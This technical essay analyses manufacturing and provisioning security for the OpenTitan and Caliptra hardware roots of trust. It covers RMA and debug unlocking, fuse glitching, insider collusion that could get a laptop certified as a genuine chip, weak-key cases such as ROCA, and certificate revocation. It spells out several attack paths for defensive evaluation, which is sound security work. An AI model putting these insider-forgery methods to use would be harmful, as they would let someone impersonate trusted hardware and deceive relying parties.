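Some chips fail after delivery, and the maker can't easily find out why while the test circuits are closed. The RMA state (return material authorization, the trade's term for sending back faulty goods) is designed to reopen them, and the maker controls its use.

OpenTitan handles the RMA token more carefully than the other tokens. The chip generates a random token while the maker is writing the chip's secrets. Code in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* stores a hash of the token beside the root key, then locks that part of fuse memory. The chip encrypts the token with the maker's public key and sends out only the encrypted copy, so the test floor never receives the unencrypted token. The maker files the copy under the device ID and keeps the decryption key in an offline HSM.

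When a chip comes back, a technician reads its ID, finds the encrypted token and has it decrypted. The test plan requires the token to stay encrypted outside the secure environment, so the chip has to go there. After the controller accepts the token, hardware erases the owner's code and data from flash and checks that they are gone. The chip enters RMA only after this check, and it can never go back to production.

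The hardware also mixes the lifecycle state into the chip's key derivation, so a chip in RMA computes different keys. According to OpenTitan, this prevents the maker from impersonating the chip's owner or recovering data the owner encrypted with the old keys.

That protection covers keys derived by the chip's own key manager. Someone with access to the test circuits might try to read the root key directly and compute the old keys on another computer. OpenTitan acknowledges a similar risk in the test states, where its limits on software access don't stop an attacker who uses the test chains. The derivation also needs a secret stored in flash, so erasing that secret should prevent the attacker from computing the old keys.

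Williams's *Enter RMA LC_STATE and check flash access and wipe* describes a test of this erasure that fills every flash partition, moves the chip to RMA and confirms that the old contents are gone. The manufacturing test plan lists no finished test for creating the RMA token or for the full return procedure.

A buyer who doesn't want the maker to have this route can ask for chips in the production end state, but then nobody can reopen a failed chip to learn whether it had a defect or was attacked.

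Caliptra's RMA path requires the token and a signal on a physical pin, but the token is written at a riskier stage. In CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide, the tester writes it with the other lifecycle tokens while the chip is fully open. If the vendor gives the tester the token instead of just its hash, someone at the test site could keep a copy and use it years later on a chip from a working server. Caliptra is supposed to clear its device secrets from its registers when the chip enters RMA, so that person should not get the chip's old identity.

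### Debugging a production Caliptra chip

OpenTitan offers no way to debug a production chip and then return it to service. The project considers this too dangerous because a debugger could take control without the processor detecting it. A safe version would also need limits on time and restarts, and protection against replay of an old permission.

Caliptra allows debugging in production, with a signature instead of a password. The requester must first set a debug pin before the Caliptra subsystem comes out of reset, which makes the hardware wipe its copies of the device secrets. The requester then asks for one of eight access levels. Caliptra replies with its device identifier and a 48-byte random number, and the requester signs both values with each of two private keys, one for an elliptic-curve scheme and one for ML-DSA, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

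Caliptra hashes the matching public keys, compares the result with the hash in its fuses for the requested level, and checks both signatures. A copied signature won't work on another chip, which has a different identifier, or in a later session, which uses a different random number. This makes the exchange much safer than sending a token in cleartext. But if a vendor burns the same hashes into every chip, anyone who holds the one pair of private keys can unlock all the chips at that level.

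The lowest level opens Caliptra's processor and the control processor beside it. The larger chip's designer decides what the other seven open, which may include test circuits elsewhere in the chip. In the running example, a level that leaves Caliptra closed could still expose the accelerator memory that holds the decrypted model. The company should ask the vendor what each level opens and who holds the keys.

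CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification permits signed unlocking in the production end state, but the access table in its provisioning guide shows no such option. A buyer who chose production end to rule out debugging might therefore receive chips that can still be unlocked for it.

The specification also describes the wipe of device secrets as temporary in one place and irreversible in another. Most likely, Caliptra erases the working copies in its registers and leaves the fuses unchanged. If so, the chip gets its old identity back after an ordinary restart. A clean attestation would then show that debugging is off now, but it wouldn't rule out that someone had used it earlier to change something in the larger chip.

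### Wrong states and electrical glitches

These locks can also fail because the maker forgets to close one. For example, some Apple laptops shipped with a security processor inside Intel's chipset still in manufacturing mode. The security firm Positive Technologies described the case in 2018, after Apple had issued a fix.

On OpenTitan, the most likely mistake of this kind is leaving a chip in the development state. The maker can give the chip an identity and a certificate in that state, even though processor debugging is open. The chip's keys differ from the ones it would have in production, but a relying party that checked only the certificate might accept it, so attestation has to report the state. The maker can't repair the mistake, because a development chip can move only to RMA or scrap. A Caliptra chip left in the manufacturing state can still move to production.

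The system builder can catch such errors by reading the state of every chip before installing it. This takes little effort because the controller's port is always available. However, a counterfeit chip could report any state its designer chose.

Glitches are harder to catch. A glitch is a brief disturbance, such as a dip in voltage or a pulse of light, that makes a circuit misread a bit or skip a step. The RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller unrelated to OpenTitan or Caliptra, shows that glitches can defeat a lock stored in fuses. In 2024, Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the fuse memory of a locked RP2350, with secure boot on and debugging disabled. In January 2025 it announced four successful entries, all of which required physical access to the chip.

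One winner, the engineer Aedan Cullen, disturbed the power supply while the chip was reading its settings from fuse memory. The chip misread them and started with debugging enabled, running two processor cores that the fuses were set to disable permanently. The RP2350's glitch detectors did not stop him. The attack changed no fuses, so after a normal restart the chip would have looked properly locked.

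OpenTitan's designers planned for this kind of misreading. Any two lifecycle states differ in at least two fuse words, and data from the wrong part of fuse memory should match no state and disable the chip. If the fuses read as all zeros, the chip appears to be in the raw state, which is also closed. The hardware reads the state once and then checks it twice more, in opposite orders. The signals that open debugging and test access are four bits wide, with 0101 for on and 1010 for off, so an attacker would have to flip all four bits at once to turn one on. These measures should make Cullen's method much harder, but only physical tests on finished chips can show how well they work.

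Another winning team, from the security firm IOActive, read the RP2350's fuse cells directly with an ion beam. On OpenTitan, the same technique should yield only scrambled data, and an attacker who undid the scrambling would find the unlock tokens only as hashes. Only the scrambling protects the root key, because the chip has to use the key itself and can't store a hash in its place.

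## Creating and endorsing an OpenTitan chip's identity

A newly packaged OpenTitan chip has a public device ID but no secret key to prove what it is. The maker provides the key in a step called personalization and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone who can misuse this step can get a laptop certified as an OpenTitan chip, and a relying party that checked the certificate would find nothing wrong.

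### What the maker vouches for

OpenTitan calls the resulting key the Creator Identity. The chip derives it from the creator root key, which depends on secrets in the fuses and the gates. The other inputs are a hash of the ROM, the lifecycle and debug state, the device ID and a hash of the fuse settings. If any input changes, the chip derives a different key, which doesn't match the certificate.

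OpenTitan allows makers to endorse a chip only if it follows the project's guidelines and standards, but the maker signs the certificate, and the signature doesn't show that anyone checked whether the chip complies. A valid endorsement proves only that someone with access to the maker's signing equipment used it to certify the chip's key.

### Whom OpenTitan trusts in the factory

OpenTitan doesn't trust the foundry or the OSAT with the chip's secrets or with those of the provisioning equipment, such as endorsement signing keys. On the factory floor, it trusts only the chip and a provisioning appliance, a local server with an HSM attached. It also assumes that only trusted components can authenticate a chip before it has an identity, and that the foundry and the OSAT don't collude to attack that step. The project mentions "some mitigations" against collusion but doesn't describe them.

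The assumption about collusion matters so much because the appliance receives only bytes from a tester that the OSAT operates, and a laptop could send the same bytes. The appliance can distinguish the chip from a laptop only if the chip already contains a secret that the laptop lacks. Someone must have put that secret there, either in the gates, where the foundry could read it, or in memory during wafer testing.

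People at the early stages may therefore know the secret but have no access to the appliance, while people at the OSAT have that access but shouldn't know the secret. If one person from each side cooperates, they can get a false chip endorsed without breaking any encryption or stealing the signing key. If one company tests both the wafers and the packaged chips, a single employee might be enough. A buyer should ask which firms did each job and whether any staff had access to both the secret and the appliance.

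You also have to trust people outside the factory. A cloud service run for the maker sends the appliance its secrets after authenticating it, so the service's administrators could misuse the endorsement process. The people who sign the appliance's programs could too, because the appliance uses secure boot and runs only signed programs.

### Injecting secrets from outside

OpenTitan's specification describes two ways to personalize a chip. In one, called injection mode, the appliance creates the secrets. The tester first moves the chip into an operational lifecycle state and loads the personalization software. The chip's ROM checks the signature on this software, so the OSAT can't replace it with its own program.

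The chip then generates a temporary key pair and sends out a message m with a tag t:

m = "OTAU" ‖ temporary public key ‖ device ID ‖ length

t = MAC(K, m)

Here ‖ joins two pieces of data, "OTAU" is a fixed label, and K is the authentication key that the chip and the appliance share. A MAC (message authentication code, such as HMAC) is a short value that depends on both the key and the message. The tester passes m and t to the appliance, which computes MAC(K, m) itself and stops if the result differs from t.

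A dishonest tester can't insert its own public key, because the tag would no longer match. But unlike a digital signature, a MAC tag can be created by anyone able to check it, so if K leaks from either the chip or the appliance, an attacker can use it to forge a tag.

If the tag is correct, the appliance generates the chip's secrets and a certificate and encrypts them for the temporary key, so only the chip can read them. The encryption also uses the appliance's private key, and the personalization software contains a list of approved appliances, so no other appliance can have made the encrypted data. The chip installs the secrets, and a final test compares the identity key the chip derives with the one in the certificate. The chip erases the temporary key when personalization is complete.

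The appliance has to calculate the identity key to certify it in advance, so it must have both the root key and the constants hidden in the gates. Together, these are enough to impersonate the chip. The maker can delete the secrets afterwards, but an outsider can't verify that it did.

### Letting the chip make its own secrets

In self-generation mode, the chip draws the secrets from its own random number generator, installs them and derives its identity key. It then sends

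m = "OTAU" ‖ length ‖ device ID ‖ identity public key

t = MAC(K, m)

The appliance checks the tag as before, signs a certificate and returns it with its own tag. The chip checks that tag before storing the certificate. The chip's request includes no fresh random number, so someone could record and resend it, but they would only get another certificate for a key that the real chip holds.

| | Injection | Self-generation |
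|---|---|---|
| Who creates the root secrets | Appliance | Chip |
| Who has held enough to compute the private key | Appliance and chip | Chip only |
| What the tester carries | Encrypted secrets and a certificate | A public key and a certificate |
| What an attacker could steal from the appliance | Secrets of every chip it serves, unless it deletes them | No chip's private key |
| What a weak random number generator on the chip exposes | The temporary key, and through it the injected secrets | The identity key |

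In both modes, anyone who steals K can have a fake chip endorsed. Self-generation prevents the factory from copying a real chip's key, as long as the chip follows the published design and its random numbers are unpredictable.

Injection only partly solves the problem of bad random numbers, because the chip still creates the temporary key with its own generator, however good the appliance's is. Someone who recorded the exchange at the tester and could guess that key could decrypt the secrets. Combining random numbers from both sources might be safer, since an attacker would need to defeat both, but neither of OpenTitan's modes does this.

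### Stolen SIM keys and weak chip keys

The best-known case involving injected secrets concerns Gemalto, which then made about two billion SIM cards a year. Each SIM contains a secret key, and the mobile operator needs a copy to recognise the card and encrypt calls. In *The Great SIM Heist* (2015), The Intercept reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that British and American intelligence agencies had broken into Gemalto's network in 2010 and 2011 to collect these keys. The agencies looked for keys that card makers were sending to operators, sometimes by email with weak encryption or none.

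The size of the theft is disputed. Gemalto acknowledged sophisticated attacks in those years and thought the agencies were probably responsible. But it said the attackers had reached only its office networks and couldn't have stolen keys on a massive scale. The documents also recorded about 300,000 keys from a Somali operator, but Gemalto said it had never sold SIM cards to that operator.

OpenTitan's injection mode is safer than emailing a file of keys because it encrypts each chip's secrets separately. The chip's maker also has less reason to keep copies than a SIM maker does, since a relying party needs only the chip's public key, whereas a mobile operator needs the SIM's secret. A maker that stored the injected secrets in a database would needlessly recreate Gemalto's problem.

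Chips can also make bad keys for themselves. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Matus Nemec, Marek Sys and three colleagues described a flaw, now known as ROCA, in software that Infineon supplied for its security chips. An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Infineon's software chose each prime in the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is a known product of small primes and only k and a are secret. This leaves far fewer possible primes than a proper method would, and the researchers found a way to recover the private key from the public key. For a 1024-bit key they estimated at most 97 days of work on one processor core. For a 2048-bit key the estimate was about 141 years, which an attacker could shorten to weeks by renting thousands of cores. In November 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards because of the flaw.

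The private keys had never left these chips, and official laboratories had certified many of the products. ROCA itself shouldn't recur in Earl Grey's identity keys, which use an elliptic curve called P-256. Almost any random number of the right size works as a private key on that curve, so the software doesn't have to construct primes.

Poor random numbers remain a danger. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025), a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), gives the example of an attack on Taiwan's national smart cards. Bernstein, Chang and colleagues recovered 184 private keys from a public register of more than two million keys. Many of the 184 shared a prime with another key, and anyone can find a shared prime by comparing the public keys.

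The same comparison would be less useful for OpenTitan. Suppose a malicious change to the random number generator left only about four billion possible root keys. In a large enough production run, some chips would share a root key. But their public keys would still differ because the hardware mixes in the device ID, so a search for duplicates would find nothing. An attacker who knew of the weakness and had the constants from the gates could still try every possible root key for a given chip. A buyer therefore needs evidence about the noise source itself, such as laboratory measurements of its raw output.

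### The system OpenTitan built

OpenTitan (2024) publishes reference software for the factory in the opentitan-provisioning repository. It divides the work among several programs. The provisioning appliance takes requests from the tester, a secure provisioning module handles operations that need the HSM, and a proxy buffer holds records on their way to the device registry, the maker's database of chips and their certificates. The buffer keeps a network failure from stopping the production line or losing the record of a chip the appliance has already certified.

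An OpenTitan chip makes its own root secrets. The code in *personalize.c* generates the device root key as two random shares, which the chip combines. It rejects the shares if words at the same position in each are equal, or if certain words are all zeros or all ones. Because of a bug, it tests only the first word of the second share for zeros. The check should catch a random number generator that has failed completely, but not one that somebody has made predictable.

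The rest of the procedure is in OpenTitan's *ft_personalize.c*. The chip first reports a hash of the personalization software it is running. After generating its secrets and restarting, it derives the identity key and builds a certificate that is complete except for the maker's signature. This certificate includes hashes of four groups of fuse settings. Some settings still have temporary values, so the software hashes the values it expects to write later and compares them with the real ones before it finishes.

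The tester sends the unsigned certificate to the appliance for signing and returns the signed one to the chip. Meanwhile, the chip makes keys for the next two boot stages and signs their certificates itself. It stores the maker's certificate in a part of flash that later software should never erase, and sends the tester a hash of everything it stored. The maker can use that hash to check that the chip received the right certificates.

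The older specification does not explain where the authentication key K comes from, and says only that its details are "outside the classification scope of this document". In the newer reference system, K comes from the 32-byte secret that the wafer tester leaves in flash, which OpenTitan's *flash_info_fields.h* calls the wafer authentication secret. During personalization, the chip derives a key from this secret and uses that key to authenticate the unsigned certificate. The appliance checks the result before signing the certificate.

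| Matter | Older specification | Reference system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of root secrets | Appliance or chip | Chip |
| Authentication key | Undefined | Derived from the wafer authentication secret |
| Data that the chip authenticates | A public key and device ID | The whole unsigned certificate |
| Signing equipment | One appliance with an HSM | Separate appliance and secure provisioning module |

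A maker who copies code from the main documentation could miss the authentication step. OpenTitan's *perso_tlv_data.h* defines four types of data that the chip and factory exchange, none of which is an authentication tag. The version of the personalization program published beside it doesn't compute one either. Without that step, the appliance might sign any public key in the right format. A buyer should ask Nuvoton which version it used and whether the appliance rejects a certificate without a valid tag.

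The maker can also add its own code to the personalization program, and that code can send extra data to the factory. Generating keys on the chip therefore does not guarantee that a particular maker's software exports only public keys. If the maker shared its source code, an independent laboratory could help check this by rebuilding the program and comparing its hash with the software hash that each chip reported, as recorded in the production logs. However, the OSAT's tester recorded those logs and could have altered them.

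In the newer code, the factory, rather than the chip, creates the RMA token. It sends the chip only a hash of the token, so the factory system has one more secret to protect.

Other parts of the specification remain unfinished. It doesn't specify which elliptic curve to use for the temporary key or what should put a chip into manufacturing mode. It also requires the manufacturer to add a counter to the encryption but doesn't define one. The pseudocode for decryption can't work as written, because it swaps the encryption and authentication keys and uses a newly generated key where it needs the chip's temporary one. A real factory may have avoided these mistakes, but because of them a maker can't claim security just by saying it followed the specification.

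### How a laptop could get a certificate

Suppose the maker uses self-generation, an employee at the wafer test site copies the wafer authentication secret, and an accomplice at the OSAT can send requests through the tester. The accomplice creates a key pair on a laptop and chooses a device ID, perhaps from a chip that failed its tests. The accomplice then uses the laptop to fill in an unsigned certificate with the settings of an ordinary production chip and compute the authentication tag from the stolen secret.

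The tag passes the appliance's check, so the HSM signs the certificate. The laptop now has a genuine certificate for a private key that its owner can copy. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the Creator Identity signs certificates for the ROM and ROM_EXT configuration and for the owner's identity key. The laptop can therefore produce the rest of the chain, with whatever code hashes the relying party expects. If the server operator in the running example bought this identity, the company would send the model's decryption key to the operator's laptop.

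The damage from a stolen secret depends on how many chips share it. If every chip from a production run has the same secret, a thief who steals it can create any number of false chips until the maker changes it. If each chip has its own, the thief needs a separate secret for each false identity. OpenTitan's header file gives the secret's size but not how many chips share it, so the maker would have to answer this too.

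Injection would make the attack harder. The laptop would receive a root key and a certificate, but its owner would also need the constants in the gates to compute the matching private key. A corrupt foundry employee might be able to supply the constants.

Nobody can detect the fraud from the certificate alone, but factory records might reveal it. If the OSAT ships 10,000 good chips but the HSM's log shows 10,001 endorsements, the maker can look for the extra one. Half of the 256-bit device ID describes the chip's origin, and OpenTitan suggests that makers use that half to record the wafer lot and the die's position on the wafer. The maker can compare these with the wafer test results to look for a certificate issued for a die that failed. Two certificates with the same device ID but different public keys would also be suspicious.

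A more careful accomplice would use the ID of a working chip, remove that chip from the line and record it as defective. The maker could still notice that it had certified a chip that the OSAT never shipped. To hide this, the accomplice would have to record the chip as shipped, which would leave a customer one chip short. That might look like an ordinary packing mistake, so it helps if customers check the device ID of every chip on arrival and report any missing.

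These comparisons work best when different parties keep the records. The accomplice may be able to change the tester's log, but shouldn't be able to change the wafer test results, the HSM's log and the customer's delivery records as well. A certificate's presence in the registry proves little, because the appliance sends the false chip's certificate there with all the others. A relying party normally can't inspect these records, but it can ask whether an outside auditor has compared them.

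### Guarding the key that signs endorsements

A thief who steals the certificate authority's private key doesn't need the wafer authentication secret or access to the factory. Richardson treats this disclosure of the key as a separate failure from losing access to it or signing something without proper authorization. The laptop attack is unauthorized signing, since the key stays secret.

Makers commonly reduce the risk with three levels of certificates. A root authority at the top keeps its private key in an HSM that nobody can reach over a network. The root signs certificates for subordinate authorities, which sign the certificates of individual chips. A subordinate has to be online while the factory is running because each chip needs its certificate quickly. OpenTitan's appliance signs with this kind of subordinate authority.

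Richardson notes that a signature from an offline key may take days or even months if it requires several people to open a locked room, and that staff may invent shortcuts to get their work done. A maker can accept such delays for the root key, which signs only a few subordinates. It needs other limits for the subordinate key, such as a maximum number of chips or a date after which the HSM stops using the key.

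Makers often back up a root key by splitting it into n pieces, any k of which are enough to restore it. In Adi Shamir's method, the key is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree k − 1, and each piece is another point on the curve. Any k pieces determine the polynomial and so the key, but nobody can learn anything about the key from fewer. If five people hold one piece each and three pieces are needed, a thief must corrupt three of them, and the company can lose two pieces and still restore the key.

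Richardson advises companies to keep both numbers secret, because an attacker could use them to work out how many people to threaten or bribe. A company can safely publish the difference, which is two in this example, to show how many losses it could survive. A buyer can also ask how many chips each subordinate certifies and how long the maker uses it.

OpenTitan provides a small program, hsmtool, that generates keys and makes signatures in an offline room, but leaves the rules about how many people must approve an operation to the HSM supplier's own tools. Readers can't tell from the public code what rules a maker set or whether it followed them.

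The same concerns apply to Caliptra. In the procedure that CHIPS Alliance recommends, the tester sends a chip's certificate request and an HMAC tag to an HSM, which checks the tag and signs the certificate. A subordinate authority has to be available during production, and the HSM can't detect a false request that has a valid tag. A vendor of either chip should be able to explain who can operate the HSM, who reviews its log, and how the vendor would learn of an extra signature.

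### Withdrawing an endorsement

If the maker discovers a false chip, it can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates that people should no longer accept. The list has an issue date and normally a date by which the next list is due. A relying party checks the list's signature and dates, then looks for the serial number of the chip's certificate. If the number is listed, the relying party rejects the chip, even though the maker's signature on the certificate is still mathematically valid.

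In OpenTitan's specification, the maker may send a CRL to the device registry, which passes it on to the chip's owners. The specification doesn't require the maker to issue a CRL, and it doesn't name relying parties as recipients. The company in the running example should get the list directly from the maker or the registry. If it relied on the server operator instead, the operator couldn't forge a list but could supply one issued before the revocation, so the company must also decide how old a list it will accept.

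The maker can revoke a single false certificate if it knows which one is false. But a thief who has the subordinate's private key can create certificates with serial numbers the maker has never seen, so the maker has to revoke the subordinate itself. That also invalidates the certificates of all the genuine chips it certified. If one subordinate certified 500,000 chips, a single theft could make them all useless for attestation until somebody replaced their certificates. Limiting each subordinate to 10,000 chips would cut the damage to a fiftieth, but the maker would have to create and protect more keys.

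The alternative is to list the good chips instead of the bad ones. *Device Attestation* allows a chip to sign its own Creator certificate, but relying parties must then check that certificate against a device registry. The maker can withdraw a single chip by changing its entry, and a thief with a stolen signing key can't pass off a false chip unless it is also in the registry. But relying parties must be able to reach the registry, and anyone who can add entries to it has the power a certificate authority would otherwise have.

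Richardson points out that the maker must also keep signing new revocation lists long after production ends, for as long as people rely on the chips. A chip may spend years in a warehouse before it is used. If the maker loses the key that signs the lists, the last list eventually expires, and a relying party that insists on a current one must reject every chip, even genuine ones.

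## Creating and endorsing a Caliptra block's identity

Every company that builds Caliptra into a chip has to give the block its secrets and endorse its key, so each vendor has its own factory and certificate authority. In the running example, one server might contain a processor, an accelerator and a solid-state drive from three vendors, each with a Caliptra block. The company with the model's key would have to judge three authorities, and careful work at one would be no evidence that the other two were careful. But a thief who stole one vendor's signing key could forge only that vendor's chips.

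The Caliptra name guarantees little about what happened in the factory, because the provisioning guide is only advice and the main specification leaves factory security to the vendor. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a product must complete a trademark audit before its maker can claim to use Caliptra, but much of the evidence may come from the vendor. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* lists the proof needed for each technical requirement, and a few requirements need a test on finished silicon. For the secret keys built into the circuit, all but one of the requirements need only a "statement of conformance".

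### Three sources for the device secret

A Caliptra block's identity starts from its UDS seed, a random number in fuse memory. CHIPS Alliance allows the seed to come from the chip's own random number generator, from outside the block, or from both.

| Source of the seed | What the vendor can know | What an attacker could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Generator on the chip | Nothing, if nobody can read the fuses | Predictable random numbers |
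| An HSM or the vendor's own method | The whole seed, if equipment outside the chip creates it | A copy at the HSM, the tester or the link between them |
| Both combined | Its own contribution, and the whole seed if the mixing happens outside the chip | Both contributions, or the place where they meet |

The 2.1 specification is inconsistent about the seed's length. Its passage on the three sources gives 384 bits, but its manufacturing steps and fuse map give 512, as do CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for version 2.1 and the provisioning guide's fuse map for subsystem release 2.1.1. The current size is therefore 512 bits, and 384 is probably left over from version 1. Nobody could guess a random number of either length, so the discrepancy matters mainly to engineers who write factory software.

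In subsystem mode, Caliptra's ROM can create the seed itself. The tester puts the chip in the manufacturing state, sets a request bit and resets the chip. The ROM checks the state, draws 512 bits from the generator and writes them into fuse memory one or two words at a time. It then has the fuse controller compute a digest of that part of the memory, which locks that part against further writing. The tester receives only a success or failure result, so the factory never has a file of seeds that someone could steal.

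CHIPS Alliance gives detailed steps only for this method. It doesn't specify how or where a vendor should combine an outside number with the chip's own. If the chip mixed them with a one-way function, an attacker would need to know both to work out the seed, which would protect against a weak generator as well as a dishonest tester. If the tester mixed them, the tester would know the finished seed, so this would be little better than supplying the whole seed from outside.

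In passive mode, Caliptra can't write to the fuses, so the vendor burns the seed using its own procedure. The seed may come from an HSM or from a generator elsewhere in the larger chip. A buyer can't tell which from the finished chip and has to ask the vendor.

### The noise source behind the generator

Generating the seed on the chip protects it from factory staff, but this depends on a noise source that Caliptra doesn't include. The larger chip supplies that circuit, and Caliptra's published logic tests and processes the output.

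The integration specification for version 2.0 describes these tests as adequate for a ROM that uses no random numbers for cryptography. It therefore does not claim that they meet FIPS, the US government standard for cryptographic equipment. But in subsystem mode this ROM takes the UDS seed from the same generator. The explanation is probably left over from version 1, when the ROM needed random numbers only to resist glitches.

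By default, one test rejects the source if more than 1,536 or fewer than 512 of 2,048 bits are ones. A source that produced 70% ones would nearly always pass. That bias alone would do little harm, because the generator condenses 2,048 raw bits into 384. A source rigged to produce predictable but balanced output would also pass this test, and would be more dangerous.

CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends that vendors set their own limits from measurements of the finished silicon instead of using the defaults. The project's checklist, as restated in Thales' *Strengthening the Fundamental Security Pillars for Caliptra*, requires the seed to come from a cryptographic generator whose noise source complies with NIST SP 800-90B, a US standard. Thales sells HSMs for this work, so it has an interest in such requirements, but a buyer can still reasonably ask the vendor for the silicon measurements.

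### What the encryption protects

CHIPS Alliance describes the seed as encrypted, although nobody has to encrypt it. The vendor burns a random number into the fuses, and the hardware treats that number as if it were encrypted data:

UDS = Decrypt(obfuscation key, seed)

Caliptra decrypts a random number with an obfuscation key, and the result, also random, becomes the unique device secret. The key is a 256-bit value that reaches Caliptra over wires from the surrounding circuit. The hardware reads it at a cold start and clears it after use.

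Reading the fuses reveals the seed, but computing the UDS also requires the obfuscation key. Someone who has both can compute the UDS on any computer and then derive the chip's identity keys, because the rest of the calculation is in the public ROM code. A vendor that creates its seeds in an HSM and keeps a copy has both, so it can impersonate every chip it has made. If the chip creates its own seed, the vendor has only the obfuscation key.

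In the simplest option, the obfuscation key is a constant in the netlist and is the same in every chip of a design. CHIPS Alliance advises the vendor to insert the key by changing the circuit just before sending the design to the foundry, so that fewer engineers see it. The foundry still receives the key, as it does any netlist constant.

The project doesn't expect such a key to stay secret for long. Its specification tells vendors to assume that any secret built into the circuit has low value, which will fall to zero within "a number of quarters". An attacker can obtain the key by destroying one chip, and nobody will be alarmed that one chip is missing. Even so, the integration specification lets each vendor decide whether to change the key when it revises the chip.

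A vendor can avoid using the same obfuscation key in all its chips with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. Each chip then has its own key, which doesn't appear in the layout. A stolen file of seeds would be useless unless the thief could also get the PUF's output from each chip. CHIPS Alliance allows either method, so a buyer needs to ask which one the vendor chose.

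The specification also requires vendors to protect the fuses so that an attacker can't read them without destroying the chip. CHIPS Alliance reasons that a thief would then usually have to slip a counterfeit chip into the supply chain to use the stolen secret, and that this is very hard. That reasoning works for a cloud company worried about thieves, but not for the company in the running example if the server operator is the attacker. The operator could destroy one accelerator to recover its keys, then use a laptop to answer the company's requests as if it were that accelerator. The operator may be willing to lose an accelerator to get a valuable model.

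### From the secret to two identity keys

At each cold start, Caliptra's ROM turns the UDS into the chip's permanent identity, called IDevID (initial device identity). In outline, it computes

identity secret = KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi")

elliptic-curve key = KeyGen(KDF(identity secret, "idevid_ecc_key"))

ML-DSA key = KeyGen(KDF(identity secret, "idevid_mldsa_key"))

KDF is again a one-way function, and KeyGen turns a random-looking value into a private key and its public key. The labels are fixed text that makes the two results differ. The ML-DSA key is included to protect against quantum computers.

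Unlike OpenTitan's Creator Identity, Caliptra's IDevID doesn't depend on the ROM, the lifecycle state, the device ID or the fuse settings. A chip therefore has the same IDevID in the manufacturing state as in production, and a certificate issued in the factory remains correct after the chip ships. The chip mixes its security state into later keys instead, so a relying party has to check the certificates for those keys too.

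The simpler derivation also makes repeated seeds easier to notice. If two Caliptra chips of the same design have the same seed and share an obfuscation key, their public keys are identical. Their certificates also have the same serial number, because CHIPS Alliance requires the vendor to compute it from the public key. If a faulty generator could produce only about four billion different seeds, the chance that at least two of 100,000 chips would match is about 69%. A certificate authority that refused duplicate keys would probably catch the fault during a large production run.

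This check wouldn't catch a generator that an attacker designed to give every chip a different but predictable seed. It also works less well if the vendor uses a PUF or mixes in a different outside number for each chip, since either would make the public keys differ.

### Getting the keys certified

The chip requests its certificates with a certificate signing request (CSR), a message containing a public key and the details to go with it. The ROM makes one CSR for each identity key and signs it with the matching private key.

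In passive mode, the vendor first burns the seed and the certificate details into fuses. The larger chip signals to Caliptra over a set of wires that it is in manufacturing, then pauses Caliptra's start-up. The tester sets a bit to request a CSR and lets the start-up continue. Caliptra puts the CSR in its mailbox, a shared area of memory, and the tester reads it and clears the bit. After that, CHIPS Alliance's numbered steps cover only returning the mailbox to normal use, so each vendor designs the route from the tester to its certificate authority.

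In subsystem mode, according to CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide, the HSM checks the request's authentication tag and signs the certificate. The tester may then store the certificate in the chip before moving the chip from manufacturing to production.

| Matter | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the seed | The vendor, by its own procedure | Caliptra's ROM, if the vendor uses on-chip generation |
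| Where the manufacturing state comes from | The larger chip's own circuits | Caliptra's lifecycle controller |
| What the published steps cover | Collecting the request | Collecting, checking and signing the request |

The mode doesn't seem to determine whether the request has a tag. The version 2.1 ROM specification includes a tag in the request format without limiting it to subsystem mode, and the integration specification doesn't limit the tag's key to that mode either. A vendor using passive mode should therefore be able to check tags, but the published steps don't include this check.

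CHIPS Alliance's main specification recommends storing a certificate's signature in fuses and a template of the certificate in the firmware, so that the chip can rebuild the certificate from them. This saves flash memory and lets the chip recover its certificate if the flash loses its contents. Fuses are practical for the 96-byte elliptic-curve signature, but the 4,627-byte ML-DSA signature would need 37,016 fuse bits. The provisioning guide instead suggests storing it in other permanent storage in the larger chip, or in a service that the chip can reach.

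Where the certificate is stored hardly affects security, because the certificate is public and any change to it invalidates the signature. But Caliptra doesn't check its own IDevID certificate, so a chip with a missing or wrong one starts normally, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a relying party rejects the chip's attestation.

The certificate expires at the end of the year 9999, and the vendor can't renew the identity behind it. If someone steals the UDS, the vendor can only tell relying parties to stop accepting the certificate. CHIPS Alliance recommends, but doesn't require, that vendors run an online service for this and put its address in each certificate. The company in the running example should check for that address before it relies on a chip. Caliptra also lets the owner create a second identity key, LDevID, partly as protection against a UDS that leaked in the supply chain.

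### The false request in version 1.0

In version 1.0, the certificate authority couldn't tell whether a CSR came from a chip, because the signature on a CSR proves only that the sender holds the private key. An attacker between the chip and the authority could discard the chip's request, create a key pair on a laptop and send a request for that key instead. The authority would then sign a genuine certificate for a key pair whose private key the attacker could copy.

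CHIPS Alliance's specification describes this attack. An attacker needs control of the tester or of its connection to the authority, but doesn't have to steal a secret or break any encryption. The project told vendors to examine their procedures for this threat. It argued that vendors have good reason to do so, because they rely on these certificates when customers return chips or use them for confidential computing.

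A vendor could still protect version 1 chips with its own measures, such as isolating the network between the tester and the HSM or giving the larger chip a separate secret for authenticating requests. These measures may be good, but they vary between vendors, and the certificate doesn't record them. The certificate may not show the version either, since the 2.1 specification still requires "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID" as the name in it. The company therefore has to ask the vendor which version of Caliptra a chip contains and how the factory protected its requests.

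### The authenticated request in version 2

Version 2 adds a tag that a laptop can't compute without a secret key. In the ROM specification's format, the chip puts both CSRs in one message and computes

t = HMAC(K, message),

where K is a 512-bit key that the chip shares with the vendor's HSM. The HSM checks the tag before it signs, as OpenTitan's appliance does. The ROM specification also describes a separate tag for each CSR, so a vendor has to settle the exact format from the ROM code before it programs its HSM.

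The tag prevents the tester from replacing the public key or changing any other detail in the request. The chip's serial number and other certificate details could still be false, because the tester burned them into the fuses before the chip made its request.

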